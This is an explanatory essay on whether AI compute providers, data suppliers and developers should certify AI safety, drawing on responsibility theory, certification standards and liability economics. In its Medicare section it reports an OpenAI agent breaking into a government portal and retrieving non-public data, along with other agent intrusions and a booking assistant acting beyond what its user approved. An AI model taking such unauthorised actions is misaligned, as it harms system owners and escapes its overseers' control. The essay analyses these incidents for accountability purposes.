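# Should those who control AI compute, data and models be responsible for certifying that AI is safe?

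## What it means to be responsible for certifying AI safety

A safety certificate is a signed statement that a product meets a stated safety standard. Regulators require one before an airliner may carry passengers, and lawmakers in several countries are considering whether artificial intelligence should need something similar. A modern AI system is built around a model, which is a very large mathematical function. A computer trains the model by adjusting its numerical settings, called parameters or weights, as it processes enormous amounts of data. Training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time, takes computing power ("compute"), data and expertise on a scale that few companies can afford. Because so few companies can train these models, one proposal is to make the companies that control the compute, data and models responsible for certifying that the resulting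 AI is safe.

In the proposal, "responsible" and "certify" can each mean several things. A cloud company might be responsible for an AI system in the sense that it helped create it, or in the sense that a court can make it pay for damage the system causes, and either can be true without the other.

### Who makes an AI system

Few AI systems come from a single organisation. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that begins with chips. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, and TSMC manufactures them. Compute providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud fill data centres with these chips and supply the computing power used to train and run models. Data suppliers collect, label, host or sell training data. They include companies whose main business is data, such as Scale AI and Mercor, and social media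 sites that license their users' posts.

The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Mistral, trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. A developer that keeps the model on servers it controls and lets customers send in requests can still correct or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and modify this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

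After a model is released, other firms may train it further on specialised data (fine-tuning) or connect it to tools such as a calendar or a payment system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or process and sets its tools, data access and permissions. The distinction between deployer and developer is not always clear. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report, treats a deployer that fine-tunes a model as a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading companies, does the same for firms that significantly extend what a frontier model can do, even if they only add tools to it.

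Some companies operate at several of these stages. Google rents out computing, holds large amounts of data, trains models and sells finished products. Cen and colleagues extracted reported business ties from more than 13,000 public documents and ranked organisations by their ties beyond their own cluster of partners. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI ranked in the top ten for compute, for data and for models. The compute and hardware layer includes 740 companies, but the ties between companies there were as concentrated as if about 18 equally connected companies shared them all. The equivalent figures were about 28 for models and 38 for data. These figures measure reported ties, not market shares, and large developers are probably overrepresented because the search started from 36 model providers. Still, it seems safe to say that the groups controlling compute, data and models overlap.

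### A hospital case

In a fictional case, a start-up rents several months of computing from a cloud company and buys training material from a data supplier, including a few million old appointment records from clinics. It trains a general-purpose model, runs some safety tests, none of which concern clinics, and publishes the weights. A software firm that the start-up has never heard of downloads the model, fine-tunes it and builds a scheduling agent, a program that takes a goal such as "shorten the waiting list" and works out the steps, including which appointments to move. A hospital buys the agent, connects it to its booking system and keeps the default setting, which lets the agent make changes without staff approving each one. The software firm and the hospital share the deployer's role, because the firm chose the agent's tools and the hospital gave it access to the booking system.

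The supplier's staff had labelled one code in the old records "routine", although some clinics used it for urgent follow-ups. The hospital also uses that code. Over two months the agent pushes back the appointments of several dozen patients who needed prompt attention, and some suffer permanent harm.

Everyone involved can blame someone else, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the downstream firm usually blames the model, while the model's provider blames the way the firm built it into the product.

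### Four meanings of "responsible for safety"

Someone who says that the start-up "should have been responsible for safety" may mean any of four things. The first is a duty to act beforehand, for instance by testing the model or checking the records. The second is the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. The third is the authority to approve the system or stop it. The fourth is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

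In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. He blamed the winter storms, which can also be responsible in this sense. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacities of a normal adult. The courts held him responsible for the deaths, which is liability-responsibility.

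A duty to act beforehand is a clear case of role-responsibility in Hart's scheme, which also has a category for liability. The scheme has no separate category for the burden of proof or the authority to stop, which are probably best understood as terms of a role. A law can give developers, as part of their role, a duty to produce evidence, or give regulators a power to refuse. Cause and capacity are facts about the parties rather than responsibilities assigned by law, and they bear on whether a given duty or penalty is fair.

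*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI and counts an actor as a cause if its contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In the hospital case, the mislabelled records, the start-up's training run, the software firm's design, the hospital's choice of setting and the cloud company's computing all pass this test. Because the test picks out all five parties, it cannot determine which of them should certify the system as safe.

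The duties look quite different. The hospital owed its patients care from the start. The supplier may have had a duty to provide accurate labels, but under its contract it owed that duty to the start-up. The start-up may have had no duty concerning clinics. Hart thought that we speak of "responsibilities" mainly where duties are fairly complex and require attention over a long period; a soldier ordered to pick up a piece of litter has a duty but hardly a responsibility. By that measure, keeping a system within its standard while others modify it would be much more of a responsibility than signing a form on launch day.

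If the hospital's purchasing rules required the software firm to show that the agent was safe for clinical bookings, the burden of proof would fall on a company that had neither trained the original model nor seen the old records. Without such a rule, injured patients would probably bear that burden much later, when they tried to prove in court what went wrong.

Authority over an AI system moves from one party to another over time. The cloud company could have refused the start-up's business before training began. The start-up could have kept the weights private, but once it published them, it could not stop others from using them. By the time patients were missing appointments, only the hospital could switch the agent off immediately.

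Liability might fall on yet another party. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for liability but far from sufficient: in negligence, the claimant must also show that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. *What's my role?* (2024) notes an exception even to the causal condition, since the law can hold a party vicariously responsible without any causal contribution of its own, as it does with employers whose staff do wrong. There is also a risk that liability falls on whoever is easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues call such a person a "liability sink", and in the hospital the obvious candidate is the booking clerk. The example they give is the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent, but was the only one held criminally liable despite well-documented engineering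 failures.

Hart's standard for capacity is low, and the people who run all five organisations meet it. Porter and colleagues argue that the agent does not, because it cannot choose to act otherwise; it can have tasks and cause harm, but it cannot owe duties. Capacity is separate from ability, which here means having the knowledge, money and skill to find a mislabelled code in millions of records. The hospital's managers have capacity but little ability to inspect a model's training.

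Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, objects that Hart's account gives too much weight to blame and its consequences. Gardner sees responsibility as primarily the ability to answer for oneself, by giving a justification or an excuse when asked about one's actions. Signing a safety certificate involves a similar kind of responsibility, because the signer accepts in advance that others may ask why they thought the AI was safe.

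### The parts of a certificate

A certificate has a signer, a claim, a standard, a checker and a consequence if the claim is false.

A company, a named executive or an outside body may sign the statement that an AI system is safe. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page from the former international forum of accreditation bodies, reserves "certification" for statements by a third party. Under this usage, a company's signed statement about its own product is a declaration, though in public debate people call it self-certification.

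The claim can be about almost anything. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, lists products, processes, data, designs, people and organisations among the possible objects. Certifying one of these can easily leave the impression that another has been certified. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate under this standard does not establish that any particular AI product meets the EU's legal requirements. The start-up could have held one throughout the two months when patients were missing their appointments.

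Certification needs a standard that someone can check, such as "never delays an urgent appointment by more than two days without a clinician's approval", because "safe" by itself is too vague to test. Standards of this kind are still scarce in AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI components built into larger systems, found that fewer than 5% of the proposals and studies it covered refer to an established standard or certification.

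The same company may both check the AI and sign for its safety. ISO/IEC distinguishes first-party checks, by the provider; second-party checks, by someone with a user's interest; and third-party checks, by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The start-up's tests of its own model are first-party, even if a consultant it controls runs them. If the hospital ran a trial before buying, that would be a second-party check. Self-checking is the norm so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either.

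IEC, the international body for electrical standards, notes in its definition of attestation (issuing a statement of assurance) that the assurance gives no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself. Any consequence, such as a fine, damages or the loss of the right to sell, has to come from a law or a contract.

This distinguishes certification from testing, auditing, licensing and disclosure. Testing produces evidence. The start-up can measure how often its model gives dangerous instructions without anyone claiming that the rate is low enough. In an audit, a qualified party gathers information and judges how far an organisation or system meets stated requirements. The result may support a certificate or prevent one. A licence is permission from an authority, which may require a certificate first but makes the decision itself. Disclosure means publishing what one knows and leaving the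 judgment to readers, so a company can fully disclose alarming test results without certifying anything.

### A strong and a weak form of the proposal

In the strong form of the proposal, each company that controls compute, data or models would certify the safety of the resulting system. For the hospital's scheduling agent, the cloud company, the data supplier and the start-up would each certify the whole system. The advantage is that none of them could then shift the blame to another, and each would have a reason to demand evidence from the others.

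When the cloud company rents out its machines, there is no agent or even a model to certify, and the start-up does not know that the hospital exists. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty attached to a role should be achievable in practice with the capabilities and support its holder has, and the strong form seems to fail that test here. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about regulation in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They argue that no single actor has a complete picture of the chain, so putting the full burden on any one of them makes it liable for matters beyond its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which would have a lot to certify, funded their research, but the argument does not depend on who funded it. Having several companies certify together does not help either, because signing jointly does not give any of them the information it lacks.

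Under the weak form, each party certifies only what it controls. The cloud company might vouch for its customer's identity, the supplier for the origin and labelling of the records, the start-up for the model's behaviour in stated tests, and the deployers for the agent's permissions and supervision. Each party could, at least in principle, know that its claim is true.

But all of these certificates could be true and the patients could still be harmed. The supplier might correctly certify that 99% of its labels were accurate, and the fatal code could be in the remaining 1%. Reed and colleagues note that some risks arise from how components interact and appear only in use. The certificates also depend on one another. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Under the weak form, then, nobody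 vouches for the agent as a whole unless somebody also certifies the combination.

The difference between the weak and strong forms depends on how much of the system one company controls. If one company had run the data centre, labelled the records, trained the model and sold the agent, certifying what it controlled would have covered nearly everything except the hospital's own decisions. Under the weak form, a company in Google's position would already have to certify a fairly large share of the system, while a start-up that rents its computing and gives away its weights would have to certify far less than under the strong form.

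## The argument that responsibility follows control

Under the weak form of the proposal, each company certifies what it controls and nothing else. This relies on a familiar idea, that people should answer for what is in their power. Applied to AI, the idea gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI system causes harm depends on certain choices, such as what data to train it on, whether to release it and what to let it do.
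2. Identifiable actors control those choices.
3. Whoever controls a choice that could have prevented a harm should answer for that harm.
4. So the companies that control compute, data and models should answer for the safety of AI.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises concern whoever controls the choices that lead to harm, and that may not be whoever controls the compute, data or models. If the harm depended mainly on the permissions that a hospital gave its scheduling agent, the argument would make the hospital responsible. Certifying safety is also more demanding than answering for harm. A company can answer for its choices afterwards, by explaining them or by paying compensation, but it has to sign a certificate before anyone knows whether harm will occur. Defenders of certification therefore need a further reason to ask for it in advance, for example that companies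 take more care when they have to sign a statement.

### What it means to control a choice

In this argument, control is the power to make or block a choice on which the harm depends. A company can have complete power over a choice that makes little difference to the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up's model would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that a cloud company could refuse to rent the start-up its machines. If the start-up would then have an 80% chance of finding an equally good supplier, the refusal lowers the risk only from 10% to 8%. We can measure how much depended on a company's choice by taking the probability of harm given what it did and subtracting the probability if it had chosen otherwise. If the cloud company rents out its machines, the difference is two percentage points, but it would be ten if no other company had enough machines.

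The cloud company might argue that someone else would have rented out the machines anyway. The political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed such excuses in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and did not accept them as a full defence. If they worked, many replaceable suppliers could make a disaster possible without any of them having to answer for it. The excuse is even weaker as an objection to a law that binds every cloud company, because such a law removes the alternative supplier, at least in the countries that adopt it, and so makes each refusal more effective.

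Control can be sole or shared. A hospital that can switch off its own agent has sole control over that choice. If two executives must both approve a release, they share control, and either can block it. But suppose that stopping a release takes two objections and both executives stay silent. Neither could have prevented the harm alone, so on a literal reading of the third premise, neither is responsible. This seems wrong, because they could have objected together. The premise should also cover harm that an actor could have prevented with others.

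A developer controls training directly, while a company that rents out the machines can stop the training but cannot choose the data or design the tests. The company can reasonably be held responsible for allowing a danger that it could see, but hardly for the details of a design it had no part in. Still, this veto gives it bargaining power. Cen and colleagues point out that companies that control scarce resources can set prices and indirectly control risks further down the supply chain. A cloud company could, for instance, make safety tests a condition of service.

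Someone can have control without using it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza imagine a learner, Sally, driving a car with dual controls. Sally steers to the right. The instructor does nothing, but would have turned the car to the right if Sally had tried to go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza say that Sally has guidance control, even though she could not have made the car go another way. An actor has guidance control when the action comes from a mechanism that is the actor's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, such a mechanism recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern and would lead the actor to do otherwise given at least some sufficient reason to. They distinguish guidance control from regulative control, which is the power to bring about a different outcome.

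The instructor's control over the pedals matters even when it goes unused. If Sally had steered towards a wall, we would want to know why the instructor did not brake. A developer that can halt a training run at any moment but has nobody watching it seems to be in a similar position.

But the argument applies only if the power to intervene is real. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a man sees a drowning child and decides not to help, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He may be to blame for not trying, but Fischer and Ravizza hold that he is not responsible for failing to save the child. A cloud company that has a contractual right to inspect its customers' work, but no technical means of understanding what it finds, may be more like this man than like the driving instructor.

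### Control divided among several companies

The claim that identifiable actors control the relevant choices is true in the sense that many of the organisations involved can be named. Cen and colleagues' dataset lists about 9,700, or 4,520 after stricter filtering. It is much harder to find out which of them made a particular choice about a particular system, partly because public documents leave out private deals.

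One response is to divide responsibility in the same way as control. Dries Buytaert makes the most direct recent case for this in *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026). Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and openly supports open-weight models. He wrote the essay partly in response to people who treat the decision to release a model as the only one that matters.

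Buytaert argues that a model does not decide which data it can reach, which tools it can use or whether it may act without approval. A model can generate a command to delete a database, but whether the command runs depends on permissions set by someone else. Buytaert offers Drupal's practice as an example of how to divide responsibility. A site owner who uses the software for fraud is responsible for the fraud, while the project's security team is responsible for how it handles vulnerability reports, including when it publishes them, because it controls that process.

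Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software, but now thinks this is the wrong approach, because the agency approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose AI model has too many uses for that. Buytaert prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars need a licence that they can lose. In many American states, a bar may also be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. For AI, Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of the files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

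This list does not include compute providers or data suppliers. The principle does not exclude them, but Buytaert's version of the argument only partly supports the proposal. The bar is perhaps the nearest equivalent to a cloud company, since it supplies something that a customer may misuse. The rule about bars works because a bartender can see that a customer is drunk. The principle does not establish whether a cloud company can see anything comparable, which depends on the facts of its business.

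Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only in exceptional cases. It should have clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or something comparably systemic, much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools. It should also have clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move it to another country or distribution channel. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but expected that one eventually would.

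The requirement that a block should reduce the danger is another way of asking about p − q, and it seems right. The demand for clear evidence is more contestable, because it puts the burden of proof on the government, while the developer has the model and most of the test results. Under a certification rule, the developer would have to produce the evidence, and uncertainty would count against release. Buytaert accepts that the strongest argument for restriction is that nobody can recall published weights. This seems a reason to want more evidence from the developer before release, even for those who agree that governments should rarely block one.

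### The objection from many hands

Dividing responsibility in this way invites the problem of many hands. Thompson raised this problem about governments, where many officials contribute to a policy. He argued for judging each official by what that person contributed, knew and was free to do, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or everyone as a group.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and confusing error messages all contributed. Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming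 liability for them. She suggested remedies including clearer standards of care and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for defective consumer software.

Thompson and Nissenbaum both deny that a harm caused by many people is nobody's responsibility. One person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If two engineers each notice a fault and each could stop the launch, both can be fully to blame for keeping quiet.

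This works less well when the way a company divides its work keeps anyone from noticing the fault. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Under guidelines on responsible AI, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers interviewed often felt that this was outside their agency, capability or responsibility, and that it belonged to the next or previous person in the chain. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that others can reuse without knowing how they work.

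Twenty-seven interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, and engineers who disclaim control may have more of it than they admit. But many of those interviewed were probably right that they lacked control, because someone who builds a general component for unknown customers does not control what the customers make. If responsibility follows control, companies can therefore reduce their responsibility by organising their work so that nobody controls very much. To prevent this, the third premise would have to apply to the decision to divide the work as well as to later decisions. For example, a manager who splits a system into ten modules controls whether anyone tests them together.

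Widder and Nafus recommend that people attend to their obligations to those they supply and those they depend on, not that every engineer be given a view of the whole. Reed and colleagues propose something similar for companies. They would keep the regulated firm that uses an AI system as the primary responsible party, but also hold its suppliers responsible according to each one's contribution, knowledge and capacity to prevent harm, as well as its control.

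### Knowledge and the responsibility gap

Since Aristotle, philosophers have recognised two main excuses: the person was forced to act, or did not know what they were doing. A person therefore needs both control and knowledge to be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's account deals mainly with control. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the view that an organisation must have both at the same time to be responsible.

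In an AI supply chain, those who control a system often don't know its dangers. A user may be able to switch a system off but not know that it is dangerous, because a supplier kept a fault confidential or never noticed it.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can predict its behaviour well enough to control it, because the machine changes its own rules as it learns. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer can in principle predict what it will do, and the operator takes over responsibility by using it as instructed. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

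Reed and colleagues say the difficulty with today's AI agents is that the user leaves the choice of means to the agent and may not be able to predict it. ASD (2026), a notice from Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, discusses a small case in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made changes in the booking system that the user had not approved and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user controlled the goal, but it would be harsh to say they controlled what happened to the other customer.

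The usual reply is that somebody chose to deploy an unpredictable machine. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compares the developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not intend the attack but knew that it could happen. Nelson is not sure that current models are quite like unlocked tigers, but he thinks the comparison is a decent way to frame the question.

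The law of negligence often works this way. Blycha, Myint and colleagues explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would occur. They argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made further harm of that kind foreseeable, so a company cannot use its agent's unpredictability as a defence. Reed and colleagues are less confident. They note that legal responsibility for agents and machines has never been absolute and depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable precautions. They expect this basis to become harder to use as AI systems become more autonomous.

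Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to tell when a gap exists. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapt guidance control from people to systems made up of people and machines, and set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
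- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

A system can meet these conditions without a person approving each step. Having a person watch a screen may not be enough if the machine would not respond to that person's reasons or the person does not understand the machine. The conditions give designers a way to try to prevent Matthias's gap. They also suggest that a company that cannot meet them should hesitate to run the system.

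With these additions, the third premise is more plausible. On this version, whoever controls a choice that could have prevented a harm, alone or with others, should answer for that choice if they knew or should have known that harm of that kind might result. This still does not establish that they should certify that AI is safe, because a company may be to blame for releasing a system whose behaviour it cannot predict and, for the same reason, be unable to certify truthfully that the system is safe.

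### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending and that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, but it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the portal held aggregate statistics, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

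OpenAI discovered the breach on about 11 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the breach to its discovery and another 30 to the email. Government staff then took almost 36 hours to open the email, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

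The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, so one company trained the model, gave the agent its task and decided what access it had. Control was therefore divided little between different parties, and it should be as clear in this case as it ever is in AI.

People still dispute whether OpenAI controlled what the agent did. The company told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend" (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, agreed that nobody had asked the agent to break in, which he considered the worrying part. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, if necessary by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Disconnecting it would have ruled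 out live web research, but OpenAI could also have restricted the agent's access or watched it more closely.

The two positions are compatible. OpenAI controlled the task, the safeguards, the access and the monitoring, but not the agent's individual steps. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracking failed because the agent did not respond to an obvious reason against entering a system without permission. It is easier to argue that tracing succeeded, since people at OpenAI chose to run a capable agent without the usual safeguards and were in a good position to understand what it could do. The company could presumably have stopped the agent on 19 June if anyone had been watching, but it did not know about the intrusion for the next 54 days.

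It is less certain what OpenAI should have known in June. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees' warnings about inadequate monitoring of tests were ignored months before another OpenAI system broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. If the report is right, OpenAI had reason to know that it might miss an agent's misconduct, but this doesn't show that anyone expected a break-in at a government portal. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only in July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported intrusions by their own models. After these reports, a company that runs a similar agent would find it much harder to claim that it didn't know the risk.

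Assigning responsibility for the 30 days after the discovery does not require a theory of machine autonomy, because OpenAI knew about the breach and had sole control over when to report it and to whom. Australian officials depended on the company even after the email, and were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing twelve days later.

Whether OpenAI controlled the agent's conduct matters a good deal in criminal law. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had them, which is very difficult if the company did not direct or foresee what the agent did. In Tucker's report, Kiran Raj, a former senior US Justice Department official, makes a similar point about American law, but another former official thinks prosecutors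 could pursue a company that tested its agents recklessly.

A government can avoid much of this difficulty by writing a different rule. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a "failure to prevent" offence that a government review suggested. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would have to examine the company's safeguards and monitoring, but would not need to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is also about safeguards. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate protection for the public.

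Under a rule of this kind, OpenAI could usefully have certified in June which safeguards the agent had, which systems it could reach and who was monitoring it. It could not honestly have certified that the agent would stay out of other people's computers. The companies that supplied OpenAI's chips, computing and training data could have certified even less. Their contributions may have been necessary for the breach, but OpenAI made the choices about access and monitoring. Under the revised premise, a supplier would share responsibility only if it had real power to stop the agent or insist on safeguards, and some reason to know that it should.

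## The argument that responsibility follows ability

In the Medicare case, the company with the most control over the agent was probably also the most able to prevent the breach. But control and ability, meaning the knowledge, money and skill to prevent or detect harm, often belong to different organizations. A cloud company can end a customer's training run in seconds but may not know whether the model is dangerous. A university laboratory that invents a way to detect hidden faults in models has a great deal of ability, but no control over whether a company releases a model.

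If duties should go to those who can carry them out well, there is a second argument for the proposal:

1. Where someone can prevent or detect serious harm from AI at a reasonable cost, somebody should have a duty to do it.
2. The duty should fall on those best able to carry it out, whoever caused the danger.
3. The companies that control compute, data and models are best able to carry it out.
4. So these companies should have the duty.

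This argument applies even if nobody has caused harm or chosen badly. But it treats the companies as a group, although a cloud company and a model developer know very different things. Like the argument from control, it also needs a further reason for asking for a certificate, presumably that outsiders cannot easily see whether a company has done the safety work.

### Capacity, cost and history

In *Distributing responsibilities*, the political philosopher David Miller (2001) discusses a general form of this idea, the capacity principle. Under this principle, responsibility for helping someone in need should depend on each person's capacity to help. For example, if a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach should go in.

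Miller does not think the principle is enough by itself. One of his objections, which Ballivian (2019) quotes and disputes in *The Capacity to Aid*, is that the principle does not distinguish how effective a rescuer would be from how much the rescue would burden them. The strongest swimmer may be frightened of the water, while a slightly weaker one might mind much less. Ballivian replies that burden has nothing to do with capacity, so two people who can save the child equally well have equally strong obligations, even if one would ruin a set of work clothes.

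This seems right about the clothes, because they matter so little compared with a child's life. In AI the costs are often large and the improvements small. One company might spend millions to reduce a risk slightly, while another could reduce it much further for less. Whether or not we count cost as part of capacity, we need to consider it before assigning the duty.

The capacity principle also leaves out how the problem arose. If a reckless sailor capsizes a boat, a strong swimmer nearby should help the passengers, but it would be odd to make the swimmer pay for the damage. Miller's own account, which Brooks calls a "connection theory", treats capacity as only one of several kinds of connection between a person and those in need. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, similarly holds that duties have many sources, including having caused harm and being able to help.

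In AI, a rule based only on present ability would tend to put the duty on rich companies with large safety teams. A start-up could then avoid the duty by not hiring anyone who understood safety. To prevent this, the principle should also count the ability a company could reasonably have acquired for the work it chose to do.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists who study law have developed a version of the argument that explicitly accounts for cost. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, assumes the aim is to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident would cause a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening without precautions, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the chance to 8%, for a total cost of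 14. Moderate care is best by this measure, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

The next step is to decide who should take precautions. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider". If the law initially made an arbitrary person pay for the accident, the cheapest cost avoider would be whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to pay to behave more safely.

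A court can rarely work this out exactly. The usual test of negligence, named after the American judge Learned Hand, already requires a difficult calculation. A defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a Yale Law Journal article, suggested that courts could leave the calculation to the parties. A court would decide only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That party would pay for the accident whether or not it had been careless.

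In one of their examples, a product occasionally makes a user's leg fall off. A warning that this happens to 0.0001% of users is accurate but not much help, because users cannot tell whether they are in that group. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or for a test that identifies the people at risk. If the product were a cosmetic with many substitutes, selling it with such a test might make the user the better decision-maker. If it were the only medicine that could save the user's life, the manufacturer probably could not pass on responsibility this way.

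A developer's warning that its model "may make mistakes" is rather like the percentage on the label. A hospital cannot tell from it which appointments are at risk. A detailed report of how the model handles clinical codes, together with a setting that requires staff approval, would leave the hospital much better able to decide.

Calabresi and Hirschoff recognised that the party best placed to judge a risk may not be best placed to act on it, and that courts would then have to compare the parties' advantages. This split is likely to be common in AI. The developer may know how often a model exceeds its instructions, while only the deployer can restrict what it does in a particular workplace. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test would make one of them pay, but it may be more useful to require the developer to tell the deployer what it knows and the deployer to use that information.

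### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that each deployment of an AI agent causes an expected $2 million of harm if nobody takes precautions. The developer can halve this by spending $0.3 million on better training and tests. The deployer can cut it by 80% by spending $0.5 million on permissions and supervision. The compute provider can cut it by 10% by spending $1 million on examining its customer's work.

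If the developer and the deployer both act, assume that the deployer's measures remove 80% of whatever harm the developer's measures leave. The remaining harm is then $2 million × 0.5 × 0.2, or $0.2 million. Adding the cost of precautions gives these totals:

| Who takes precautions | One deployment | 50 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2.0m | $100m |
| Developer only | $1.3m | $50.3m |
| Deployers only | $0.9m | $45m |
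| Developer and deployers | $1.0m | $35.3m |

With one deployment, the deployer is the cheapest cost avoider and should act alone. The developer would have to spend $0.3 million to remove another $0.2 million of harm.

With 50 deployments, the developer still spends $0.3 million, because it improves the model once for everybody. Each deployer has to set up its own permissions and supervision, so together they spend $25 million. The developer's measures now remove another $10 million of harm, at a cost of $6,000 per deployment. Calabresi and Hirschoff make the same point with a $100 safety device that prevents ten accidents and so costs $10 per accident prevented.

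For n deployments, the total in millions of dollars is 0.9n if only the deployers act and 0.3 + 0.7n if the developer acts as well. Joint action is cheaper from the second deployment onwards. The deployers' work is still needed at scale, since relying on the developer alone would be worse even with 50 deployments. But anyone looking for a single cheapest cost avoider would choose the deployers and, at 50 deployments, miss a saving of $9.7 million.

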